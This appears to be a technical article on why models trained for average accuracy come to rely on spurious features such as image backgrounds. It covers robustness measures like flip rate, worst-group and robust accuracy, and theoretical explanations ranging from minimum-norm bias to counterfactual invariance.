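# Robustness to changes in irrelevant features as a training goal separate from average accuracy

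## What robustness to irrelevant changes means, and how it differs from average accuracy

A machine learning model is robust to irrelevant changes if its prediction stays the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't affect the correct answer. The change might be to the background of a photograph, a person's name, or a stray sentence in a prompt to a language model. Average accuracy, the usual measure of a model's quality, is the share of test examples the model gets right. A model can have high average accuracy and almost no robustness of this kind, because standard tests seldom include the changes that would expose the weakness.

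### Training and testing on the same distribution

In supervised training, developers collect examples, each of them an input x paired with a correct answer y, called the label. A loss function assigns a number to every prediction, small when the prediction is close to the label and large when it is far off. Training then adjusts the model M to make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

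(1/n) × [loss(y₁, M(x₁)) + … + loss(yₙ, M(xₙ))]

This procedure is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes as standard. It is meant to achieve high accuracy on i.i.d. test data, meaning examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the training examples.

Developers often make the training and test data similar themselves. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling allows a fair test of whether the model has learned more than the individual training examples, but it discards information about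 which patterns hold from one writer to the next. Any accidental pattern in the training data will also appear about as strongly in the test data, so a model that depends on it will lose no accuracy on the test.

A core feature is a part of the input that bears on the correct answer. A spurious feature is a part that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but that whoever sets the task judges should not affect the prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a thought experiment about telling cows from camels in pictures. Most of the cows are in green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so a network can reduce its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The animal's shape is the core feature and the landscape is the spurious one.

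In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran pictures of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, the top five labels included "beach" but not "cow". They also trained a classifier on animal photographs from fixed cameras in the American Southwest. It got 19% of images wrong at the camera locations it had been trained on and 41% wrong at new locations in the same region. This second experiment measures the effect of a distribution shift, a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. A new location changes the lighting as well as the scenery, so the rise in error cannot be attributed to the background alone.

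### Two models with the same accuracy

A test set might contain 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass, so that the background matches the animal in 950 of the 1,000 photographs. A match this close is not unusual in research. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a synthetic version of the cow and camel problem in which animal and background agree with probability 0.95 to 0.99.

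Model A recognizes the animal, and its 50 errors are unrelated to the background. Model B uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, so it is right on the 950 photographs where the background matches the animal and wrong on the other 50. Both models have an average accuracy of 95%, so we can't use that measure to tell them apart.

Swapping the backgrounds, so that every photograph keeps its animal but gets the other landscape, is an irrelevant change. Such a change, also called a spurious-feature perturbation, is an edit that alters a spurious feature but leaves the core features and the correct answer unchanged. After the swap, model A gives the same 1,000 answers as before, including the 50 wrong ones. Model B changes all 1,000 of its answers and is now right on only 50. The difference also matters for unedited photographs. In a region where half the cows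 and half the camels stand on sand, model A would still be right 95% of the time, but model B would be right only half the time.

### Measures of robustness

The most direct measure is the flip rate, the share of examples whose prediction changes when an irrelevant feature changes. It is 0% for model A and 100% for model B. Counterfactual invariance is related to a zero flip rate, but it is stricter and idealized. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines it to mean that a prediction would have been the same had the spurious feature taken another value.

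Worst-group accuracy can be measured without editing any inputs. The tester sorts the existing test examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and reports the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group. The cow and camel photographs form four groups. Model B correctly classifies all the photographs in the two large groups and none in the two small, mismatched groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Model A should score near 95% in each group, although in a group of 25 one extra error lowers the score by four percentage points. Average accuracy hides this difference between the models because it weights groups by their size, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes in reporting both measures. The two mismatched groups make up 5% of the photographs, so getting all of them wrong lowers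 average accuracy by only five points.

Trained networks show the same pattern in milder form. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. A network trained by ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set and 60.0% on the worst group. In a second dataset, of celebrity faces, the task was to tell blond hair from dark, and the groups combined hair colour with gender. Average accuracy there was 94.8%, and accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%.

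Robust accuracy is the share of examples that a model gets right under every allowed value of the spurious feature. The corresponding loss is robust error. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, write z for the core features and s for the spurious feature, and set two quantities side by side:

Error(M) = E[loss(y, M(z, s))]

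RobustError(M) = E[max over s′ of loss(y, M(z, s′))]

Here E is the average over test examples, and s′ ranges over all the values the spurious feature can take. To compute robust error, the tester holds each example's core features fixed, tries every value of s′ and records the largest loss, then averages the recorded losses over all examples. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Robust error is never smaller than ordinary error, because the values tried include the original value of s. Khani and Liang treat equality between the two errors as the ideal, and a model that doesn't use s always achieves it.

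A model can have equal error and robust error and still be bad. Suppose model C answers "cow" to everything. Its answer never changes, and its error and robust error are both 50%. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about regression, where a predictor that uses no features is perfectly invariant but predicts poorly. Model C lacks selectivity, the ability to ignore changes that should not matter while still responding to those that should, such as replacing the cow with a camel.

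| Measure | Model A (uses the animal) | Model B (uses the background) | Model C (always "cow") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | about 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy | 95% | 0% | 50% |

A poor worst-group score does not by itself prove that a model relies on the spurious feature. Model C scores poorly because it fails on camels whatever they stand on. In real data, a small group may be hard for an unrelated reason, such as blurrier photographs. Flip rate and robust accuracy avoid this ambiguity by comparing each example with an altered copy of itself, but the copy must be made without disturbing the core features. That is easy when the change is to a name in a sentence, but cutting an animal out of one scene and pasting it into another can leave traces that themselves affect the prediction.

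### How flips cancel in an average

Testers sometimes check robustness by comparing accuracy before and after an irrelevant change. This catches model B, whose accuracy falls from 95% to 5%, but it can miss a model whose answers flip in both directions. Suppose another model gets 950 of the 1,000 photographs right, and that after an irrelevant change 10 of its right answers turn wrong and 10 of its wrong answers turn right. Its accuracy is still 95%, but its flip rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

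In general, the change in accuracy is the share of answers that turn right minus the share that turn wrong. The flip rate is the sum of the two shares, plus any changes from one wrong answer to another when there are more than two possible answers. Robust accuracy counts an example as wrong whether its answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It is 94% here because only 940 photographs are answered correctly in both versions. In a task with two possible answers, every flip means that one of the versions is wrong, so robust error equals the flip rate plus the share of examples that are wrong in every version, which here is 2% plus 4%.

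In current language models, irrelevant text can make correct answers more likely on some questions and less likely on others while average accuracy stays the same. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed long strings of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, stayed at 78.0%. But its chance of answering a given question correctly shifted up or down by an average of 4.3 percentage points, after a correction for sampling noise. Among the tenth of questions with the largest drops, the chance fell by an average of 19.7 points.

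Flip rate and accuracy are still related. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines how often language models change their answers when the options of a multiple-choice question appear in a different order. Measuring this flip rate requires no answer key, but with K options and an accuracy of A across all the orderings, the rate cannot exceed K × (1 − A), because a model whose answer changes between orderings must be wrong in at least one of them. Even where this cap imposed no limit, more accurate models tended to flip less, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Accuracy on the unaltered examples alone does not cap the flip rate, so model B can have 95% accuracy on those examples and a flip rate of 100%.

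### "Spurious" as a judgement about the task

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal: it arises by chance or because some third factor drives both variables. Machine learning researchers mostly mean something else. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% appealed to causation. Some 44% called a correlation spurious because it fails to carry over to new data, 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, 28% because it is harmful and 18% because a human would not use it. (A paper could give more than one reason.)

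These criteria can disagree with the statistical one and with each other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other. But their relationship is stable, so a forecaster could reasonably use it. Online abuse targets certain minorities more than other people, so mentions of those groups help predict whether a comment is toxic. A toxicity filter that uses this information will wrongly flag harmless comments by and about the people it should protect. The objection to such a filter is the harm it does, so evidence that the correlation is real doesn't answer it.

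The same feature can be legitimate in one application and spurious in another. Veitch and colleagues discuss a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. Replacing a comedy actor's name with a romance actor's changes the prediction, because the name carries information about genre. They write that whether using genre is reasonable depends on the application. Genre may help if the purpose is to guess the rating as closely as possible, but it interferes with measuring what the reviewer thought of this film. In the cow and camel example, if someone wanted to sort the photographs by habitat, the landscape would be the core feature and the animal a distraction.

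Flip rate, worst-group accuracy and robust error therefore always depend on a stated list of features that should not matter. Two teams with different lists can correctly report different flip rates for the same model. Once the list is chosen, how often a model flips is a matter of fact, just as accuracy is once someone has decided how to label the data. Average accuracy on i.i.d. data cannot determine which features belong on the list, because a spurious feature and a core feature may predict the label equally well in such data.

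### The difference from adversarial perturbations

Much robustness research concerns a different kind of change, small perturbations chosen to make a network fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a network misclassify an image. They found such perturbations by searching for changes that would maximize the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a faster method, which computes how the loss responds to each pixel and then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. In their demonstration, changing pixels by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record was enough to change the network's classification. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*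 (2026) still defines an adversarial example in much the same way, as a natural-looking input produced by a small, well-crafted perturbation meant to cause a wrong output.

An irrelevant change can be large and obvious. Replacing the pasture behind a cow with a desert alters most of the pixels, but the animal is still a cow. The change is irrelevant because it doesn't affect the correct answer, whereas an adversarial perturbation counts as small by a numerical distance. An irrelevant change also requires no knowledge of the model or intent to cause an error. For example, a farmer might simply photograph a cow on a beach.

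The mathematics is nevertheless similar, and Khani and Liang note that work on input perturbations uses the same form of robust error. Both take a maximum over possible changes, but over different sets. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, write the adversarial loss of a linear model with parameters θ as

E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)²]

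where δ is a perturbation added to the whole input X, ε is the largest size allowed, and ⟨X + δ, θ⟩ is the model's prediction for the altered input. The perturbation may touch core and spurious features alike, provided that it stays small. In robust error as Khani and Liang define it, only the spurious feature may change, and it may change as much as its range of values permits.

Protection against adversarial perturbations can weaken protection against changes in irrelevant features. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty image classifiers trained adversarially, meaning on perturbed images, and found that they relied on backgrounds more than classifiers with standard training did. Their analysis of a linear model suggests that this depends on how the perturbations are limited. If the limit applies to the total perturbation, an attacker can concentrate it on the core features when the model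 uses nothing else. When the model also uses spurious features, the attacker has to spread the same total across more features, so adversarial training favors using them. If the limit instead applies to each feature separately, the attacker can perturb the spurious features without perturbing the core ones any less, and the effect appears only if the spurious features have a larger numerical scale than the core ones.

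## Why minimizing average error makes models rely on irrelevant features

The objective of empirical risk minimization (ERM) has no term for how a model's predictions would change if a spurious feature changed, so it penalizes reliance on that feature only when the reliance causes errors in the training data. Theorists have found several ways in which relying on a spurious feature lowers the loss, or lets a model reach the same loss with smaller weights or less training. These explanations rest on different assumptions, and more data reduces the problem in some of them but not others.

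### Noisy core features

Sometimes the core features don't determine the answer. The Stanford AI Lab's account of Khani and Liang's work gives the example of a blurred photograph, where the background provides extra information about an object that is hard to make out.

Suppose the cow and camel photographs are so blurred that the animal's shape indicates the right answer only 90% of the time, while the background still matches the animal 95% of the time. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are independent. In 1,000 photographs, shape and background will disagree about 140 times. The background will be right in 95 of those cases and the shape in 45. The most accurate rule is therefore to follow the background whenever they disagree, which is what model B does. It scores 95%, compared with 90% for a model that uses only the shape.

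Reliance can also be partial. Let the label y have mean 0 and variance 1, and let a model see a core feature z, equal to y plus noise of variance a, and a spurious feature s, equal to y plus independent noise of variance b. The linear predictor with the lowest average squared error gives s a weight of

a / (a + b + ab)

This weight is zero only if a is zero, meaning the core feature has no noise. If both noise variances are 1, z and s each get a weight of one third, and the average squared error is 1/3 instead of the 1/2 achievable from z alone.

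Neither more data nor a larger model removes this kind of reliance, because both bring the trained model closer to the best predictor, which uses s. Measuring the core features better can remove it, and the Stanford AI Lab suggests collecting more expressive features, such as high-resolution images. An i.i.d. test doesn't expose the problem, because relying on s raises the score.

### Reliance when the core features are sufficient

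Khani and Liang show that a model can rely on a spurious feature even when the core features determine the answer exactly. They study noiseless linear regression, in which the core features z determine both the label, y = θ\*ᵀz, and the spurious feature, s = β\*ᵀz, for fixed weight vectors θ\* and β\*. Since s is a function of z, it adds no information about y. There are fewer training examples than core features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training selects the fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent on a linear model does this if it starts from zero, because every update is a linear combination of training inputs, so the weights stay at zero in every direction orthogonal to those inputs.

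In the paper's smallest example, θ\* = [2, 2], so y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and s = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The only training example is z = [1, 0], with s = 1 and y = 2. A model without s must give z₁ a weight of 2, and the smallest-norm choice for z₂ is 0, so the squared norm is 4. A model with s needs only θ₁ + w = 2, where θ₁ and w are the weights on z₁ and s. The sum θ₁² + w² is smallest when the two weights are equal, so θ₁ = w = 1, and splitting the weight between two features reduces the squared norm to 2.

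The trained model predicts z₁ + s. Changing s from 1 to 3 in the training example, with z fixed, raises the prediction from 2 to 4, although the correct answer is still 2.

The general formula comes from the same minimization. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let Π be the projection onto the directions that those inputs span. For a given w, the core weights must satisfy Zθ = Z(θ\* − wβ\*), and the smallest solution is θ = Π(θ\* − wβ\*). The total squared norm is then

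‖Πθ\* − wΠβ\*‖² + w²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (β\*ᵀΠθ\*) / (1 + β\*ᵀΠβ\*)

In the example, Π keeps only the first coordinate, so the numerator is 2, the denominator is 2 and w is 1. The numerator measures how much the rule for the label and the rule for the spurious feature agree in the directions that the training data cover. Changing s by Δ while the core features stay fixed moves the prediction by wΔ. Khani and Liang prove that this sensitivity always gives the model with s a higher robust error than the model without it, if s can vary over a wide enough range.

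An i.i.d. test can fail to detect a model's reliance on s. If α is 2, the prediction z₁ + s equals 2z₁ + 2z₂, which is exactly right, on any example where s follows its usual formula. The model therefore has zero error on i.i.d. test data, even though its prediction changes by one unit for every unit change in s. The model without s has higher average error in this case because it never learned a weight for z₂.

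More data of the same kind doesn't remove the reliance on s. If the training set gains a second example, z = [0, 1] with s = 2 and y = 2, the data cover both directions of z, but the smallest-norm fit still gives s a weight of 1. Adding an example that breaks the usual relation, z = [1, 0] with s = 3 and y = 2, forces w, the weight on s, to be 0, because the same core features and label now appear with two values of s. Extra parameters don't have this effect, since they create more perfect fits without ruling any out.

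### Why balanced data is not enough

A natural remedy is to collect data in which the spurious feature and the label are unrelated. Khani and Liang describe a proposal by Dixon and colleagues to add comments to a toxicity dataset until each identity term appears equally often in toxic and non-toxic comments. This reduced the problem, but Wang and colleagues later found that models trained on balanced data could still be sensitive to the spurious feature.

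The formula for w explains how. With S and Y as the lists of spurious values and labels in the training data, it becomes

w = Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Y / (1 + Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹S)

Balancing makes SᵀY zero, but the numerator also contains the matrix ZZᵀ, which depends on the core features. Take four examples with labels 1, 1, −1, −1 and spurious values 1, −1, 1, −1. The data are balanced because the spurious feature matches the label in two examples and contradicts it in the other two. Suppose the core features of the four examples are perpendicular to each other, with length 1 in the matching examples and length 2 in the others. The numerator is then 1 − ¼ − ¼ + 1 = 1.5 and the denominator is 3.5, so w is about 0.43. Shorter core features require larger weights, so using s reduces the weights more for the examples with short core features, and in those examples s happens to match the label.

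Khani and Liang prove a more general result. For any list of labels and any list of spurious values, if neither is a constant multiple of the other, they can construct core features for a training set and two test sets that all share those labels and spurious values. Using the spurious feature s then lowers the error on one test set and raises it on the other. Knowing how often each label occurs with each spurious value therefore isn't enough to determine whether a model will rely on the feature, or whether relying on it will hurt.

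### Regularization and model size

Developers often use regularization, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss, because it usually improves accuracy on new data. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show that it can also make a model rely on spurious features. They study linear regression with noisy labels that depend only on the core features. Unlike in Khani and Liang's analysis, the spurious features correlate with the core ones but also vary independently of them. They measure reliance by keeping an example's spurious features, replacing its core features with those of an unrelated example, and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the spurious features.

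With more examples than features and no penalty, the expected reliance is zero. Adding a penalty favors spreading weight over correlated features, so reliance rises. A very large penalty shrinks all the outputs, which reduces reliance too. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, for Gaussian data with uncorrelated core features of equal variance and enough examples, the penalty that minimizes i.i.d. test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and still increasing with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on i.i.d. validation data will therefore choose one that produces some reliance.

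Making the model larger doesn't avoid the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli also analyze a model that passes its inputs through a fixed random layer and trains only the final weights. When it has many more parameters than training examples, it behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even if the developer sets none. This built-in penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the number of input dimensions, but not as parameters are added. In their experiments, a two-layer network trained on coloured digits also relied substantially on colour, even with almost no explicit penalty.

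### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why models rely on spurious features even in classification tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core features determine the label perfectly, and only the spurious feature's distribution changes after training. They begin with an abstract version of the cow and camel problem. The core feature equals the label, 1 or −1, and the spurious feature usually has the same sign, so the training data consist of four distinct points.

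They consider the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest-norm weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The margin is the label multiplied by the classifier's score, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. On the four points, this classifier puts no weight on the spurious feature, however strongly that feature correlates with the label. The simple version of the problem therefore doesn't reproduce the reliance on spurious features seen in practice.

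The explanation also depends on real examples varying in difficulty. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed to fit MNIST digits, or the small photographs in CIFAR-10, grows with the number of examples. They suspect that larger samples include rarer and harder examples, but they treat the growth as an observation and don't explain it. W_all is the norm needed to classify the whole training set from core features alone, and W_min is the norm needed for just the minority of examples where the spurious feature contradicts the label. Since the minority is small, W_min is much smaller than W_all. A classifier can therefore have a smaller norm if it uses the spurious feature for the majority and core features for the remaining examples. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms a geometric skew.

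When the spurious feature takes the values 1 and −1, they prove that its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√(W_min / W_all) ≤ w ≤ (W_all / W_min) − 1

If the norms are equal, the upper bound on the feature's weight is zero and the classifier ignores the feature. If W_min is less than a sixteenth of W_all, the weight is above one half. Reversing the feature's sign then lowers a majority example's margin by more than 1, so the classifier misclassifies any such example whose margin was exactly 1.

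Nagarajan and colleagues looked for this effect in a neural network by drawing coloured lines through CIFAR-10 photographs. They drew a vertical line through the middle of each of the three colour channels and a horizontal line through the first. Each line had one of two brightness values, which gave 16 possible combinations, and they assigned a different one to each of the ten classes. The lines matched the class in half of the training images and took one of the other nine classes' combinations at random in the rest. When the lines no longer went with the classes at test time, the accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image network, fell by at least 10 percentage points. The network had relied on the lines even though half of its training images contradicted them. The geometric explanation is less secure here than in the linear case, because a deep network has no equally clear notion of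 margin. The researchers instead measured how far the weights moved during training, and found that this distance grew with the number of images.

Collecting more examples in the same proportions raises both norms, W_min and W_all, so the theory gives no reason to expect the skew to disappear. Adding enough minority examples to bring W_min close to W_all would remove it. The argument applies to any linear model large enough to fit all the training data, so increasing capacity further does not remove the skew. The spurious feature is as helpful in i.i.d. test data as it was in training, and mistakes on the small minority have little effect on average error.

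### Statistical skew

Even in the four-point problem, where the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, a model trained for a finite time does not. Nagarajan and colleagues call this second effect a statistical skew. Let p be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label, and let u and w be the weights on the core and spurious features. With the exponential loss, which is e to the power of minus the margin, the average loss is

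p·e^−(u + w) + (1 − p)·e^−(u − w)

Gradient descent in continuous time, starting from zero, then gives

u + w = ln(1 + 2pt)

u − w = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

where t is training time. The weight on the spurious feature rises quickly and levels off at ½ ln(p / (1 − p)). The core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically, so the ratio of w to u falls very slowly. For p = 0.95, the ratio is about 0.24 at t = 1,000 and 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. Training a thousand times longer only about halves it.

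At the start of training, all examples have the same loss, so the updates follow the average correlation between each feature and the label. The weight on the spurious feature therefore grows in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of examples in which that feature agrees with the label. Once the model fits the data, the gradients become tiny, and later updates take exponentially long to undo the early ones.

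In this problem u is always larger than w, so the model classifies all four points correctly, including the minority ones, and average and worst-group accuracy are both 100%. At t = 1,000, relying on the spurious feature causes an error only if that feature contradicts the label and is more than about four times its usual size, which doesn't happen in any i.i.d. test example.

To isolate this skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that didn't, and repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no new points, so it leaves the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on this data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on equal numbers of each copy, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with coloured lines. More data in the same ten-to-one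 ratio would leave p unchanged, so the remedy is again to change the proportions. The theory covers linear models and doesn't establish how model size affects the skew.

### Label noise

Some training labels are wrong, and a large model can fit them by memorizing individual examples. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show that the difficulty of memorizing them favors spurious features. In their linear model, each input contains core features, spurious features and many nuisance features. The nuisance features are random and unrelated to the label, but they make each example distinctive enough to memorize. The core features classify every example correctly before label noise is added.

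Qiao and Low compare a classifier that uses core and nuisance features with one that uses spurious and nuisance features. Both can fit the training data perfectly, but they must memorize different examples. With correct labels on the original 1,000 cow and camel photographs, the core classifier memorizes nothing and the spurious one memorizes the 50 with mismatched backgrounds. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the core classifier must memorize the 200 mislabelled photographs. The spurious one must memorize 230, made up of 190 mislabelled photographs whose backgrounds match the animal and 40 correctly labelled ones whose backgrounds don't. It doesn't have to memorize the other 10 mismatched photographs, because their wrong labels agree with the backgrounds. The core classifier's advantage therefore shrinks from 50 memorized examples to 30.

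In general the advantage is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η), where n is the number of examples, γ is the share in which the spurious feature matches the true label, and η is the share of wrong labels. Qiao and Low prove that the spurious classifier has the smaller total norm, with high probability, if

‖core weights‖² − ‖spurious weights‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C

where C is the average cost of memorizing one example. The left side is the extra norm that the core rule needs because it is more complex. Noise lowers the right side, so a smaller difference in complexity is enough to make gradient descent prefer the spurious feature.

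More data raises the right side, making the model less likely to rely on the spurious feature, unless the correlation is perfect or the labels are pure noise. In Qiao and Low's simulation with 1,000 examples and a 99% correlation, the classifier was almost perfect on the minority group when the labels were clean. As they added label noise, its error rose much faster on the minority group than on the majority, and gathering more data reduced both errors. A larger model doesn't help, because the argument already assumes one big enough to memorize all the training data. Label noise also makes an i.i.d. test less informative. On the photographs, a core classifier would score 100% and a spurious one 95% with clean test labels, but 80% and 77% if the test labels were as noisy as the training labels.

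The evidence from real images is weaker. When Qiao and Low added 10% label noise, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 81.5% to 64.6% on a version of Waterbirds and from 71.7% to 65.4% on a version of the celebrity photographs. But noise can lower worst-group accuracy without increasing reliance on a spurious feature. Qiao and Low suspect that the failure is milder in practice, because pretrained models need fewer training steps and so memorize less, and because the spurious feature isn't always the easier one to learn. For example, gender may be harder to recognize than blond hair in the celebrity photographs.

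### Simplicity bias

Several of these arguments assume that the spurious feature is simpler than the core one. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules before complex ones, or instead of them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. The researchers built images by placing an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Either half was enough to identify the class. Shuffling the digits between images reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference, so the networks had learned nothing usable from the photographs.

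Shah and colleagues found that networks trained on synthetic data used only the simplest feature, even when complex features were more predictive. This made average accuracy lower than it could have been, but a tester would notice only by knowing that a better rule existed. Combining several networks or training on adversarial perturbations didn't remove the bias. The datasets were built with a sharp contrast between simple and complex features, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely.

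Bombari and Mondelli use another definition of simplicity, in which a feature is simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as with a uniformly blue background. They made the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs less simple by spreading their variation more evenly across directions. Reliance on the backgrounds fell, but i.i.d. test loss rose.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes how this bias develops during training in a simplified model of very wide networks. In this model, the network initially learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature if βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c, where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α reflects how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. If α is 0.95, the spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature.

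*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network throughout training. The label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input is informative alone. A third, spurious input agrees with the label in most examples. The weights on this input grow exponentially and soon determine almost every prediction. The examples where it agrees with the label then have large margins and contribute little to the gradient, which suppresses learning of the same-sign rule. This happens even when there is enough data that the network would learn the rule if the spurious input were absent. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples where the spurious input agrees with the label and 0% on the rest.

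That theorem requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero, so average accuracy tends to 100%. When the minority share is fixed and large enough, the network in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations learns the core rule later and eventually classifies both groups perfectly. But some of its neurons still respond to the spurious feature.

The simplicity bias also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with an idealized version of Muon, a newer optimizer for neural networks. In linear networks with several layers, gradient descent learns the components of the solution one at a time, from largest to smallest, while the idealized Muon learns them all at the same speed. The idealized Muon can therefore learn rare patterns sooner, but it is unclear whether removing the simplicity bias makes models rely less on irrelevant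 features. The paper also cites work suggesting that faster learning may increase reliance on spurious features.

### How the effect of more data can reverse

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when more data helps. They treat learning as compression and assume that a network selects the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

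cost of describing the rule + N × (excess cost per example)

N is the number of training examples, and a more predictive rule needs fewer excess bits per example. A complex rule takes more bits to describe but may save bits on every example. If a core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a spurious one and saves 0.1 bits per example, the network should switch to it at 10,000 examples. Below that number, more data promotes robustness.

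Above some larger number, it can do the opposite, because if the core features don't predict the label perfectly, the better predictions from a still more complex rule that also uses spurious details will eventually outweigh its added complexity. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST digits with a simple spurious feature, colour, and a complex one, a set of small watermarks that the network had to memorize. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory treats each rule as using a separate set of features, whereas the networks shifted gradually from one to another.

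In the watermark experiments, the networks relied most on the digit's shape at an intermediate amount of data, then relied on it less as they learned the watermarks with more data. The core features were noisy, as in the blurred photographs, so using the watermarks lowered the average loss, and the networks would score better on an i.i.d. test.

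## When a model can be guaranteed to ignore a feature

A low average loss does not guarantee that a model will ignore a spurious feature. The natural additional requirement is that its predictions stay the same when the feature changes. This is hard to enforce with ordinary training data, which seldom contain the same example with and without the change. Developers can sometimes make altered copies and train on the pairs. The theory in this section covers what is possible without such pairs, using either a record of the spurious feature or data from several sources.

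### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues write Z for the spurious feature, which Khani and Liang call s. X(z) is the input that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, with probability 1,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

If X is a film review and Z is the film's genre, then X(comedy) and X(romance) are the reviews that the same person, with the same opinion of both films, would have written of a comedy and of a romance. An invariant predictor gives both reviews the same rating. Only one of these reviews exists, so nobody can check the definition directly on ordinary data.

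Veitch and colleagues therefore look for a consequence of invariance that they can observe in such data. They prove that an invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that Z doesn't affect. If that part is statistically independent of Z, the predictions must be too. Its independence from Z depends on whether the text causes the label or vice versa.

### Two causal structures

Suppose a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will receive. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. The spurious feature is sentiment: changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. Sentiment and votes may still correlate because of a third factor, the product type. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers may be quicker to mark a review as helpful. This is confounding. It doesn't create any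 correlation between sentiment and the parts of the text that sentiment leaves alone, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

f(X) ⊥ Z

where ⊥ means "is independent of". The predictions must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews.

Now suppose the model predicts the star rating that a reviewer gave a film. The reviewer's opinion comes first and the text expresses it, so the label causes the text. The spurious feature is genre. If fans of romantic comedies rate films more generously than fans of horror, reviews of romantic comedies will contain more praise, even if genre has no effect on how people express praise. The words of praise then correlate with genre, but only through the rating. Among reviews with the same rating the correlation disappears, so the condition is

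f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

where the bar means "given".

The way data is selected can also create a correlation between genre and rating. A film dataset might include only films with at least 100 reviews, and perhaps only excellent horror films get that many. When the text causes the label and selection is the only source of the correlation, an invariant predictor must again satisfy the condition given Y. This result requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that once Z and the part of the text unaffected by Z are known, the rest of the text provides no further information about the label.

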